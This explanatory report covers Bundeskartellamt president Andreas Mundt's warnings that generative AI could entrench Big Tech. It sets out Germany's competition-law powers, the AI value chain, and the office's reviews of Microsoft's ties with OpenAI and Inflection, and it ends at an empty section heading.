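# Andreas Mundt on generative AI and the market power of Big Tech

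## Who is Andreas Mundt, and what powers does his office have?

Andreas Mundt is a German lawyer who has been president of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's federal competition authority, since 2009. The office, in Bonn, prosecutes cartels, reviews company takeovers and acts against firms that abuse their market power. Since 2023 Mundt has warned that generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, could make the largest technology companies even more powerful, because they already control much of what is needed to build it. He usually means Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, known together as Big Tech.

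Mundt was born in Bonn in 1960, studied law there and in Lausanne, and entered the federal economics ministry in 1991. From 1993 to 2000 he worked on labour and social law for the parliamentary group of the Free Democrats, a pro-market liberal party. He then joined the Bundeskartellamt. According to its *President & Vice President* page, he handled banking cases there, ran the international unit from 2001, and ran the general policy division from 2005. He became president in December 2009, according to re:publica's *Andreas Mundt*, a speaker profile from a Berlin conference on digital society.

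Few other heads of national authorities have his standing abroad. From 2013 he chaired the steering group of the International Competition Network (ICN), in which more than 140 competition agencies compare methods and look for common solutions. The Bundeskartellamt's *ICN Annual Conference in Edinburgh (#ICN25) from 7 to 9 May 2025* (2025) records that he handed the chair to Andrea Marván, the president of the Mexican authority, and kept a seat in the group.

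Mundt is nearing the end of his time in office. Competition lawyers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf said farewell to him on 30 November 2026 in a post on their blog, D'Kart's *Adventskalender 2026* (2026). They wrote that he was retiring after 17 years in charge, but gave no exact last day and named no successor. They promised to share any news about the succession in their Advent calendar.

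### The president and the decision divisions

The president runs the office and speaks for it, but its decision divisions decide the cases. A chair and two other officials rule on each case by majority. Most divisions cover particular industries, where their work includes merger control, abuse control and inquiries into whole sectors (Bundeskartellamt, *Changes in heads of decision divisions*, 2025), while two others prosecute cartels in every industry. In May 2025 the Bundeskartellamt (2025) made its 7th Decision Division responsible for information technology, including cloud computing.

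Mundt cannot give any of these divisions instructions in a case. D'Kart describes the presidency as an odd post because its holder heads the authority alone but has no control over its most important decisions. The president can still exert influence through the press, on the international stage and by launching ideas, and the blog's team thinks Mundt mastered all of these.

His warnings about AI are therefore not rulings. When Mundt says in an interview that a technology may entrench a company, that company does not have to change anything. A division that later opens a case has to establish the facts, hear the company and defend its decision in court, and it may disagree with him. Readers easily confuse his warnings with the office's decisions because the press release on a decision usually quotes him.

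Mundt became known for his work on digital markets through two cases about personal data. In February 2019 the office found that Facebook was dominant among social networks in Germany and prohibited it from merging data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites with people's Facebook accounts unless they freely agreed. The company, now called Meta, fought the order in court, and the office closed the case in October 2024, after Meta had given users more choice. In January 2023 the office sent Google a formal warning over the terms on which it collects and combines user data, and that October Google made binding commitments to let users refuse the combination of their data across a range of its services. Mundt explained the link between the cases the week of the warning, in Bloomberg News' *German Google Data Probe Targets Heart Of Digital Dominance*. He said that hardly anyone else gets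 data at such speed, scale and variety, and that investigations into data processing could get at the "roots" of dominance. He wanted to know where market control comes from and why a company becomes an ecosystem, meaning a set of linked products that customers find easier to stay in than to leave. He was not talking about AI, but the idea that power can come from holding an input fits AI rather well.

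### From chips to applications

The inputs to generative AI form a value chain, a sequence of stages from raw material to finished product. It begins with specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Cloud providers install thousands of these chips in data centres and rent out the processing power, or compute. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A developer uses compute and a very large stock of text, images and other data to train a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that can support many applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants and search engines that answer in full sentences. These applications often reach people through a phone, browser or office program that another company controls.

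Some companies work at a single stage, while others are vertically integrated, meaning they work at several. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, holds data from its search engine and YouTube, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its own products. Anthropic, which began as a start-up in 2021, trains a competing family of models called Claude and rents part of its compute from Google. Google is therefore both Anthropic's supplier and its rival. It could hurt Anthropic by raising the price of compute or by serving its own models first when chips are scarce, but it also earns money on every hour that Anthropic rents. Whether Google has more reason to hurt Anthropic or to keep it as a customer depends a good deal on how easily Anthropic can move to another cloud.

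Renting compute to a competitor is lawful. The office can intervene only under one of four powers, each with its own trigger.

### Merger control

The office can review a link between companies before it takes effect if the deal is large enough and of a type that German law covers. These types include buying a whole company or a substantial part of its assets, buying shares that bring a stake to 25 or 50 per cent, and any other link that gives one company a "material competitive influence" over another.

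This influence requires less than control. It is enough that the other company can be expected to consider the investor's interests when it competes. For example, a software group might buy 15 per cent of an AI developer and receive a board seat, access to confidential plans and a veto over some decisions. The group could not run the developer, but the developer would hesitate to launch a product that harmed the group. EU merger control applies only when an investor gains control, so the German standard covers more partnerships and minority stakes. The office applied it to Microsoft's ties with OpenAI.

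The second condition for review is size. Ordinarily, the companies must have combined worldwide revenue of more than €500 million, with one earning more than €50 million in Germany and another more than €17.5 million there. A young technology company can be worth billions and still have too little revenue to meet this test. WhatsApp had very little revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014. In 2017 German legislators therefore added a transaction value threshold, which lets the office review a deal worth more than €400 million even if the target has almost no revenue, as long as the target has substantial operations in Germany. That last condition matters for AI because a very expensive foreign start-up may have hardly any German business yet. It was decisive when the office looked at Microsoft and the start-up Inflection.

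A government bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, is meant to balance control of economically important mergers against the work that reviews create for companies and the office. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the three revenue thresholds would rise to €750 million, €75 million and €20 million. The office objected that higher domestic thresholds could leave a gap in merger control. It also wanted to replace the requirement that a target have substantial operations in Germany with a test of the deal's effect there. The government kept the requirement but softened it, so that a target would qualify if it could be expected to have significant activity in Germany within two years. The changes were still only proposals on 14 October 2026, when experts gave the Bundestag differing opinions of them,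 according to Jeglinski (2026) in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*.

Authorities in some other countries can call in deals that fall below their thresholds. Mundt was cautious about such powers in *A Q&A with Andreas Mundt*, an interview with the trade publication GCR. He said they can suit certain jurisdictions but that merger filings could become unmanageable worldwide if all 140 ICN members had them.

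Once a deal qualifies, the companies must notify the office and wait. The office has one month for an initial review and normally up to five months in total if it conducts an in-depth review. It can prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition, especially one that creates or strengthens a dominant position. The law presumes dominance from a market share of 40 per cent. Often the office can allow a deal on a condition instead of prohibiting it. In March 2026 it let the construction group Strabag buy a regional road builder after the road builder had sold an asphalt plant to an independent buyer, which kept the combined share of the local asphalt market below 40 per cent. Interventions are rare. The federal government counted six in merger control for 2023 and 2024 together in its statement on the activity report of the Bundeskartellamt (2025).

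### Abuse control, Section 19a and the Digital Markets Act

Ordinary abuse control lets the office act without a deal when a dominant company uses its position unfairly, for instance by shutting out rivals or imposing terms that customers could refuse if they had an alternative. The office has to define the market, then show that the company dominates it and that the conduct is abusive. The Facebook order rested on these rules. Companies that suffer from an abuse can also go to court, and the Federal Court of Justice made that easier in February 2026 in a dispute between a hotel and Booking.com. According to SZA, a claimant who wants the conduct stopped need not prove that damage has already happened. It is enough that the conduct is objectively capable of impairing the claimant's ability to compete.

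The office takes years to define a market and prove dominance, and in a young field the market's boundaries may have changed by the time it finishes. Section 19a of the competition act, in force since 2021, gives the office a two-step alternative for a handful of very large companies.

First the office decides whether a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets". It considers the company's dominance on individual markets, its financial strength, its vertical integration, its access to data and how far other businesses depend on it to reach customers. The office can designate a company without finding it dominant. A designation lasts five years and prohibits nothing by itself. The office has designated all five Big Tech companies, ending with Microsoft in 2024.

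In the second step, the office can prohibit a company from using practices listed in the section. These include favouring its own services over those of rivals, using data from different sources to raise barriers to entry, and making it hard for users to take their data elsewhere. The company can defend a practice as objectively justified, but it bears the burden of proof. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which removes one round of litigation.

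The office can apply Section 19a and the ordinary abuse rules together, as it did against Amazon in the first half of 2026. Amazon had hidden or removed offers on its marketplace when it thought other retailers were charging too much. The office considered this a breach of both sets of rules and ordered Amazon to give up an economic advantage of €59 million. According to SZA, Mundt's comment on the case focused on the fact that Amazon runs the marketplace and also competes there with the retailers whose prices it was capping.

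Section 19a resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the European Commission enforces, but differs in scope and procedure. Under the DMA, the Commission designates particular services of a large platform, such as a search engine or an app store, and a fixed list of duties then applies to them without a separate ruling on each practice. Mundt told Bloomberg News that Section 19a puts an entire company under heightened review and allows the office to examine new business practices, whereas the DMA bans only the conduct it lists. He expected to use Section 19a mainly for matters just outside the DMA's reach. Google's commitments of October 2023 follow that division, since they leave out the services that the Commission had already designated. The German approach is slower because the office has to make its case one practice at a time.

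### Remedies after a sector inquiry

The fourth power is the newest and the least tested. In a sector inquiry, the office investigates a whole market without having to suspect a particular company. Until 2023, such inquiries usually ended with a report. An amendment in force since 7 November 2023 allows the office to impose remedies under a new Section 32f if it finds a significant and lasting disruption of competition, even if nobody has broken the law. In its statement on the Bundeskartellamt's report, the federal government describes the tool as meant for markets where competition does not work but the office cannot open a classic cartel or abuse case.

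The remedies can tackle tacit coordination among large suppliers or make it easier for new competitors to enter. As a last resort, the office can break up companies, but only those that are dominant or that it has designated under Section 19a, a group that in principle includes Big Tech. The office can also require companies in a troubled sector to notify mergers below the usual thresholds, and it has been examining this for waste management.

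Bank (2026), in *The Bundeskartellamt must finally make use of its new powers to intervene*, writes for the campaign group Rebalance Now that the tool has enormous potential and that the office has made only limited use of it. The second point is fair, though the office's caution only partly explains it. In March 2025 the office opened its first proceedings towards such remedies, on the wholesale trade in fuel, and asked two price information services, Argus Media and S&P Global, for data. In April 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf ruled that the two did not have to comply until it had decided their appeals. According to SZA, the judges doubted that the office may issue binding requests for information in such proceedings, or impose remedies on firms that do not themselves trade in fuel. Parliament had tightened Section 32f with effect from 1 April, but the court had the same doubts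 about the new version. The office has taken the matter to the Federal Court of Justice and suspended the proceedings until that court clarifies the law.

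## Why does Mundt expect generative AI to strengthen Big Tech?

Mundt made his case gradually, mostly in interviews and press conferences between October 2023 and June 2025. He first focused on the inputs that the large companies already own, and later added arguments about the products through which people will use generative AI.

Mundt gave the first part of his argument in an October 2023 Reuters interview, which BusinessLIVE published as *German antitrust head warns AI may boost dominance of big tech*. He said that anyone who wants to build AI needs "powerful servers and vast amounts of data", and that the big internet companies have both. He thought AI could strengthen these companies, but he also thought the field was still competitive and that a smaller provider's model might become popular enough to turn into "a kind of operating system, a new platform". His office, he said, had to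 make sure that nobody stifled competition early.

### Servers and data

Servers matter so much because training a leading foundation model can require thousands of chips running for weeks or months. In January 2025 Mundt told GCR that the cloud is "the infrastructure for AI". He found it hard to imagine a successful large language model (a foundation model that works with text) that did not rely on hyperscalers. He also worried about lock-in, since customers that have built their systems around one cloud find it hard to move to another. According to osna.fm's *Cloud Giants Face Antitrust Scrutiny*, an undated news summary, he said the office was examining whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft exploit this lock-in.

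The evidence on compute mostly supports him. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, written for the think tank Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep), Küsters and Kullas (2026) examined each stage of the value chain and compared it with their March 2024 assessment. Compute still worried them most. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon Web Services held 30 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft Azure 20 per cent and Google Cloud 13 per cent. Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the market for AI training chips. (The study also gives 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a report on graphics cards for PCs.) Switching from Nvidia means rewriting a lot of code, because many AI programs depend on CUDA, the software Nvidia supplies with its chips. Electricity has become a bottleneck too. Several hyperscalers plan data centres that draw a gigawatt,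 and few other companies can secure that much power.

The cloud shares are only a rough guide to who supplies AI developers, because they cover every kind of computing, from payroll systems to websites. Renting helps newcomers that could never afford to buy the chips, and specialised providers such as CoreWeave now compete for the same customers. Google makes the most credible alternative to Nvidia's chips. If it succeeds, Nvidia will lose some of its power, but Google is one of the companies that Mundt worries about, and it will gain.

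Efficiency gains make it much cheaper to catch up with older AI models. They probably help less at the frontier, where developers tend to put the savings into bigger models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on training its V3 model, although that sum covers only the final training run, not earlier research. Küsters and Kullas also cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

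Mundt's point about data is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a search engine, a social network or a video platform, and they build some of the world's best models. Küsters and Kullas rate the competition problem in training data as moderate, partly because developers can buy the data they lack. OpenAI's licence for News Corp's journalism, for example, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Developers can also generate training data with other models. DeepSeek refined its R1 model this way, mainly with about 600,000 reasoning samples. And in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving feedback, well-designed tasks matter more than large amounts of web text.

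Mundt's case is stronger for data that rivals cannot buy. osna.fm's *AI Competition Concerns Emerge in Europe*, another undated summary, reports that he singled out Google's search engine and YouTube, and Meta's social networks, in a Handelsblatt interview. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google. It is examining, among other things, whether Google trains its own AI on YouTube videos while preventing rival developers from doing the same. Exclusive control of the biggest video archive might protect a company from competition, even though a very large stock of ordinary text no longer offers much protection.

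### From chips to the front end

Mundt's language grew sharper in June 2024, when he presented the office's annual report. He called AI a "first-class fire accelerator" for anti-competitive tactics and said it would make all the existing problems worse, according to Bloomberg's *AI Will Fuel Antitrust Fires, Big Tech's German Nemesis Warns* (2024). He meant that AI would help spread market power that already existed, not create it from nothing.

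The office's press release, published the same day, omitted the fire metaphor. It quoted Mundt as seeing a "great risk" that digital markets would become more concentrated and that power would grow at different stages of the value chain, "from chips to front end" (Bundeskartellamt, 2024). The front end is the part of a product that the user sees, such as a chat window or a search box. Mundt mentioned Nvidia at the press conference but did not present it as a target, and he said the office had not yet opened an investigation specifically about AI.

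That December, in the Bundeskartellamt's *Review of 2024* (2024), Mundt explained that he was thinking about the whole chain because Big Tech was present in almost every part of it, from data to the cloud to its own language models. A company in that position can serve its own models first when chips are scarce. It can also put its own assistant in front of customers who already pay for its software, and cover years of losses with profits from advertising or online retail, neither of which a rival that only makes models can do.

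But a company can be present at a stage without winning there, and Meta is the best example. It has money, data centres, billions of users and more personal data than almost anyone, yet its Llama 4 model disappointed many observers, as Küsters and Kullas note. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models and later began to offer Anthropic's Claude to business customers too. If owning the inputs were enough, Microsoft would hardly need to sell other companies' models. Mundt's list of advantages shows which companies can keep competing, but it doesn't establish that they will win.

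### The two-thirds figure

Capital is the only input for which Mundt gave a number. At the June 2024 press conference, he said that Nvidia and Big Tech together account for two-thirds of global investment in AI, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *AI as an accelerant for market concentration*. The newspaper gives no source, period or definition for this figure. Buying shares in a start-up and building a data centre for one's own use are both investments in AI, but counting one or the other would give very different totals.

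The closest match is a December 2023 estimate by the research firm PitchBook. Generative AI start-ups raised about $27 billion that year, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google accounted for $18 billion of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2023). If Mundt had this estimate in mind, he went beyond what it shows. It covers only those three companies' deals with start-ups in a single year, with Nvidia counted separately, and leaves out their spending on their own research and data centres. The $18 billion may also overstate what the three companies invested. *Generative AI boom largely funded by a handful of tech companies* (Hammond, 2023), in the Financial Times, describes it as the size of the deals they struck, which could include money from other investors.

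The total also depends on very few deals. Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI, and up to $4 billion from Amazon and up to $2 billion from Google for Anthropic, add up to as much as $16 billion. The estimate is therefore good evidence that three large companies financed two start-ups on a scale that venture capital did not match, but a poor guide to AI investment in general. The share is also from 2023, so it doesn't show where more recent money came from. AI start-ups of all kinds raised $192.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025 alone, according to PitchBook data in the cep study.

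### An ecosystem without a gate

At the same press conference, Mundt said that the large US companies had so far been "only" the gatekeepers of their ecosystems. With AI, he said, there would no longer be a gate, just closed ecosystems, and consumers would have less choice. Bloomberg also reported his view that people will not be able to get out and look for alternatives.

A gatekeeper, such as the owner of an app store, controls businesses' access to customers. The developer of a music app may have to pay a commission and follow rules it dislikes, but people can still see its app next to the store owner's own. In a closed ecosystem, the owner meets customers' needs itself, so other businesses can't reach those customers through it.

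Suppose an employee needs a contract translated. Until recently, she would have used a search engine to find several translation services and perhaps tried two. The search engine might have listed its own service first, but she would still have seen the others. Now she can click once on the AI assistant in her word processor and get a translation without seeing any other service. The translation may be perfectly good, and she saves ten minutes.

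This customer never compared the independent translation service with anything, so it did not lose her on price or quality. It loses her revenue and the corrections that would have helped it improve. If enough people do the same, the service falls behind, and then even a curious user has less reason to look for it. The same thing happens when a search engine answers a question about phone contracts in full sentences and nobody visits the comparison site. Nobody has blocked a rival in either case. This is awkward for a competition authority, which can measure how far down a list a search engine has pushed a competitor but can't do so when the user sees only a single answer.

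Some evidence from 2025 supports Mundt here. Microsoft has put Copilot into its office software, where it reaches millions of business users with very little effort from them, and Google has put Gemini into products across its range. Küsters and Kullas were more worried about this stage, where AI reaches users, in 2026 than in 2024. They add that users cannot take their conversation history to another provider, which makes it harder to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025), an article on competition in the AI value chain, likewise says that the danger of locking in users and shutting out rivals is greatest downstream, close to the user, particularly where companies combine models with phone operating systems.

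Meta did something close to what Mundt predicted. In October 2025 it barred competing AI providers from WhatsApp's business tools, which they had been able to use until then, while keeping its own assistant available in the app. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025, and Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, spoke of preventing "irreparable harm to competition in the AI space".

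OpenAI took the opposite approach. That same October it let outside companies, including Booking.com, Spotify and the property site Zillow, offer their services inside ChatGPT, and it has also added a way to pay there. OpenAI thus controls a gate between companies and their customers, as older platforms do. An assistant can translate a contract by itself, but it needs an outside company to provide a hotel room. Mundt's closed ecosystem therefore seems most likely for services that consist of information, such as translations, summaries and comparisons. For most other services the gate will probably survive, and its owner will decide which companies appear and on what terms. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, may make searching easier but may also steer people's choices.

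ChatGPT's move into this business also fits what Mundt said in 2023 better than what he said in 2024. OpenAI was the smaller provider whose product became popular enough to turn into a platform. Consumers may still end up with one powerful intermediary, but it need not be one of the five companies he usually means.

### Competition between models

In the Handelsblatt interview, Mundt acknowledged some competition among what he called base models, the foundation models that run applications such as ChatGPT, but he thought it was limited to that part of the market. In December 2024 he also spoke of AI's "enormous potential" before turning to its dangers.

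The rivalry has turned out to be considerable. The OECD counted 9 language-model developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active models that take in and produce text rose from 22 to 453, and prices fell. The count of developers doesn't measure their size, and three of the 47 could still dominate the market. But the leaders have changed as well. In 2024, Küsters and Kullas expected the winner to take most of the market and OpenAI to largely keep its lead. By January 2026 they had dropped that view, and in their summary they describe competition between models as "currently working".

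As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Of the three, only Google is an old platform. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. They matter for competition because a customer can run them on any cloud or on its own machines, and so can switch to them if a leading developer raises its prices.

Customers do not always use that option. Küsters and Kullas cite an analysis by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Closed models, which only their developers control, handled 80 per cent of the traffic, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Many users chose a closed model even when an open one was both cheaper and better. OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of the world market, and its users probably find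 switching easier than most people do. If even they stay with familiar models, competition may hold prices down less than one would expect from the number of models available.

Whether Anthropic and OpenAI count against Mundt's argument depends partly on how independent they are. Both grew with hyperscalers' money. A significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI reportedly consisted of credits that OpenAI could spend only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The investment therefore came back to Microsoft as business, and OpenAI had good reason to build its systems around Azure. Nvidia has similarly invested in start-ups that use the money to buy its chips. Küsters and Kullas call this circular financing. It gives a young company the compute it needs but ties the company to its investor as a supplier.

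OpenAI and Anthropic depend less on any one hyperscaler than they did in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI signed a large long-term cloud contract with Oracle, which reduced its reliance on Microsoft, and Anthropic has had both Amazon and Google as investors from early on. Several suppliers now want the two companies as customers, so they can bargain in a way that a small start-up cannot. But they still depend on the small group of companies that can supply compute at the scale they need, and new entrants depend on that group even more.

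So Mundt can be right about the cloud even though competition between models works. A hyperscaler that rents compute to several rivals earns money whichever of them wins. Küsters and Kullas respond to the objection that a market this competitive needs no intervention. They argue that models compete because several developers could still get chips, data and specialists, and that this competition could fade if the next generation of models needs more compute and electricity than most developers can buy. DeepSeek is a reason to doubt this forecast. Mundt's fears would come true only if access to compute got worse for everyone who does not own it.

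### Which of his concerns do other authorities share?

In Rome in October 2024, representatives of the G7 countries and the European Commission adopted a joint statement on AI and competition. The Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024) lists three risks from the statement. A few powerful suppliers, some of them active at several levels of the market, might control crucial inputs. Companies might extend their power into neighbouring markets. Cooperation between Big Tech and smaller AI firms might also weaken competition.

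The first two are Mundt's arguments about inputs and the value chain, worded more cautiously. The third covers the partnerships with start-ups that his office has examined in individual cases. The list does not include his claim that ecosystems will lose their gates, or any prediction that AI will make existing problems worse across the board. The G7 described what could go wrong, whereas Mundt sounded fairly sure in June 2024 that it would. The statement shows that his concerns are mainstream among competition authorities, but it does not independently confirm them, because his office took part in the summit.

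Mundt later went beyond the G7 list. In a speech in Berlin on 11 June 2025, he warned that the power of a few global providers could make the economy and society dependent on them and endanger the sovereignty of the state, according to the conference report *Wettbewerb als geniales Entmachtungsinstrument* (König, 2025). This concern is as much political as economic, because a public authority that runs on a foreign cloud might have this problem even if three providers were competing fiercely for its business. In its annual report of June 2026, the office focused more on competition and wrote that AI services were changing conditions in many markets and could entrench existing power, according to *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on the technology site ifun.de.

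Others give the benefits more weight. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, finds signs that generative AI creates openings for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms with stronger capabilities. The Swiss competition authority wrote in March 2026 that AI can speed up innovation and make markets easier to enter, depending on who has access to key resources and how powerful companies behave (WEKO, *Künstliche Intelligenz und das Jahr 2025*, 2026). It promised to take up cases if it saw signs of dominant companies obstructing rivals or of algorithmic collusion.

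## What happened when his office examined Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection?

On 21 September 2023 Mundt warned that cooperation agreements between Big Tech and AI start-ups could in effect be mergers. *Watch out for AI cooperation agreements that are really mergers* (Gil, 2023) reports that he mentioned the agreements Microsoft, Google and Amazon had with smaller partners. His office was already examining the best known of these, between Microsoft and OpenAI. The Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates its decision to 23 September, two days after the warning, so the analysis must have been nearly finished when he spoke.

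The office announced in November that Microsoft did not have to report its links with OpenAI. A year later it ended a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a smaller start-up, with much the same result. In both cases it found that Microsoft had done something that counts as a merger under German law without buying the company, but the office lacked the power to examine whether the merger harmed competition.

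### OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in a deal that gave it access to OpenAI's technology. The companies later deepened their partnership, and in January 2023 Microsoft committed billions more under revised contracts. The office had to decide whether there was a concentration, the legal term for a merger or any other link that merger control covers, and if so, whether the companies had to notify the office of it.

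According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, Microsoft gained material competitive influence over OpenAI as early as 2019, or in 2021 at the latest.

The second answer depended on timing. The transaction value threshold requires substantial operations in Germany, which OpenAI did not have until 2023. ChatGPT had come out only in November 2022. Microsoft acquired its influence before OpenAI had enough business in Germany to meet the threshold.

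Companies may still have to notify the office if they strengthen an existing link, so it also looked at how the contracts and economic terms had developed. It could not conclude that the link had deepened in a way that mattered for competition. This is surprising because Microsoft had just committed several times its first investment, but an investor that already has a say in a company's plans can put in more money without getting a bigger say. The press release does not identify which terms led to the finding, so outsiders have little idea how close the decision was.

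The office kept some other powers over the partnership. Because it does not treat Microsoft and OpenAI as one group, their agreements have to comply with the ordinary ban on agreements that restrict competition. Since September 2024, Microsoft as a whole has also been subject to Section 19a, according to the Bundeskartellamt (2024). Both sets of rules cover the companies' conduct, but neither lets the office decide whether Microsoft should have gained its influence over OpenAI.

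Mundt said that the office would have to re-examine the partnership if Microsoft's influence grew. At least one possible reason to do so arose in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself and Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the new for-profit company. German merger control can apply at several levels of shareholding, one of which is 25 per cent. The reorganisation did not necessarily give Microsoft more influence, however, and it is unclear whether the office re-examined the partnership. In August 2026 the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), the bill to amend the competition act, still listed Microsoft and OpenAI among the deals that the office had been unable to examine, which suggests that there had been no full review by then.

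### Inflection

Inflection, which started in 2022, trained its own foundation models and ran a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's language model and signed funding agreements with the company, according to the legal commentary site LexBlog. Lawyers call this kind of deal an acqui-hire, in which the buyer takes on a company's staff, and often rights to its technology, without acquiring the company.

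Microsoft denied that this was a merger. According to *Acqui-hire* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Noerr, Microsoft told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that the employees had chosen to resign and had signed individual contracts with Microsoft, and that the assets it had acquired were mere "factors of production".

In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA reasoned that a business is an activity and need not be a legal entity, so it asked whether Microsoft had acquired enough to continue what Inflection had been doing. AI models go out of date quickly without continued development, so the development team is the core of the business. With the licence as well, the team could continue Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without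 other assets.

The German office examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and Inflection's shareholders and also concluded that taking on the staff and obtaining the technology rights together amounted to a de facto takeover, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). The shareholder contracts suggest more than recruitment, because an employer that is only recruiting has no obvious reason to sign anything with the owners of the company its recruits are leaving.

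The price, more than €400 million, was also high enough. But Pi had too few users in Germany for Inflection's operations there to count as substantial, and the office closed the case. LexBlog notes that the office's guidance treats monthly active users as a suitable measure for digital services.

| | OpenAI | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Result published | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| What Microsoft obtained | Influence, through investments and cooperation contracts | Almost all staff and rights to the technology |
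| Concentration under German law? | Yes, from 2019 or 2021 | Yes, in March 2024 |
| Size of the deal | $1 billion in 2019, billions more from 2023 | More than €400 million |
| Substantial operations in Germany? | Not until 2023, with no deepening of the link found | No, too few users of Pi |
| Duty to notify? | No | No |

The requirement that stopped both reviews keeps the office from demanding filings for deals that affect nobody in Germany, and international law requires some connection between a merger and the country that reviews it. But AI start-ups often look for a large partner before they have many customers, because they need money and compute to build the product. A review at that point could still change the terms of the partnership, but by the time the start-up has millions of German users, the contracts are years old.

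### Can merger control reach acqui-hires?

Mundt presented the Inflection result as a qualified success. He said it showed that German law can also cover "less traditional takeover plans in the digital sector", and that the transaction value threshold lets the office review acqui-hires and prohibit them if necessary. In his view, the buyer in such a deal hires a company's specialists to acquire its competitive potential.

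He had a point about the legal principle, because the office's position had changed considerably. In 2017 it prohibited the ticket seller Eventim from taking over Four Artists, an agency for musicians. Two years later the agency's managing director and 27 of its 45 employees joined a new Eventim subsidiary. According to Noerr, Mundt called this "annoying" but said that Eventim did not have to notify it. Under the reasoning in the Inflection case, a company that did the same today would at least have to consider merger control, although Eventim's case involved client relationships rather than a technology licence.

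Noerr welcomes the change, arguing that large technology companies often use acqui-hires to get around the duty to notify. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* also supports it, provided that the group of employees has a market position of its own that it can take to the new employer, but acknowledges that other German scholars disagree. LexBlog is more cautious. It says that the office has significantly widened the meaning of a concentration, that companies will find it harder to know when they must notify, and that it is unclear whether the courts will accept the new reading. Closing the case did not settle that question, because Microsoft had no prohibition to challenge.

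Prohibiting an acqui-hire would also be harder than Mundt made it sound. The office would in effect be telling people that they may not take a better-paid job, at least for a time, and the German constitution protects the freedom to choose one's work. Forcing the buyer to spin off the team would defeat the purpose of the deal. The academics therefore suggest compromises. Microsoft might have had to lend some of the Inflection staff to a competitor for a fee, for perhaps three years, or to license their later work. It might also have had to give up non-compete clauses so that the staff could join a rival. But German merger law rules out remedies that require continuous supervision of a company's behaviour, which could make some of these hard to use.

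They also want authorities to consider the market for talent. Employees may get a raise when a large company hires the whole team, but they also lose an employer that might have bid for them later. If a few buyers absorb enough start-ups, those buyers will have less reason to offer good pay and conditions. The loss of Inflection alone probably made little difference to AI researchers, because several well-funded developers were competing for them, but a long series of such deals might matter.

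### What other authorities found

The UK regulator, the CMA, could review the deal because UK law lets it examine a merger if the companies together supply at least 25 per cent of a product in the UK and the deal adds to that share. It found that Microsoft and Inflection met this test, based on web visits to chatbots in February 2024, although Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. The CMA reached this finding by counting ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, on the grounds that the 2019 investment had allowed Microsoft to influence OpenAI's policy. The buyer's size could therefore bring a tiny target under review in the UK, whereas the German transaction value threshold required the target to have substantial operations of its own.

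The CMA found that it had jurisdiction and cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 without an in-depth investigation. Pi was about as capable as many of its rivals and put more emphasis on emotional intelligence, but it had not sustained its user growth. Competitors didn't see it as much of a threat and could easily have copied its features. Inflection's plans to supply models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard from saw anything that made its models more attractive than established alternatives.

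The CMA examined these markets worldwide, so its conclusions are relevant to Germany too. The German office probably would not have found a serious problem if it had been able to continue. Inflection therefore illustrates the gap in the law better than the harm that gap might do. OpenAI is the more worrying case, because it went on to build one of the world's most widely used AI products and the German office never assessed the effects of Microsoft's influence.

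The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a concentration, but the companies did not meet its revenue thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal anyway. They withdrew their requests after the European Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute over the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. On 18 September 2024 the Commission announced that it would take no decision. Mundt later told GCR that the legal reasoning behind such referrals had never convinced his office.

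### Mundt's proposals and the 12th amendment

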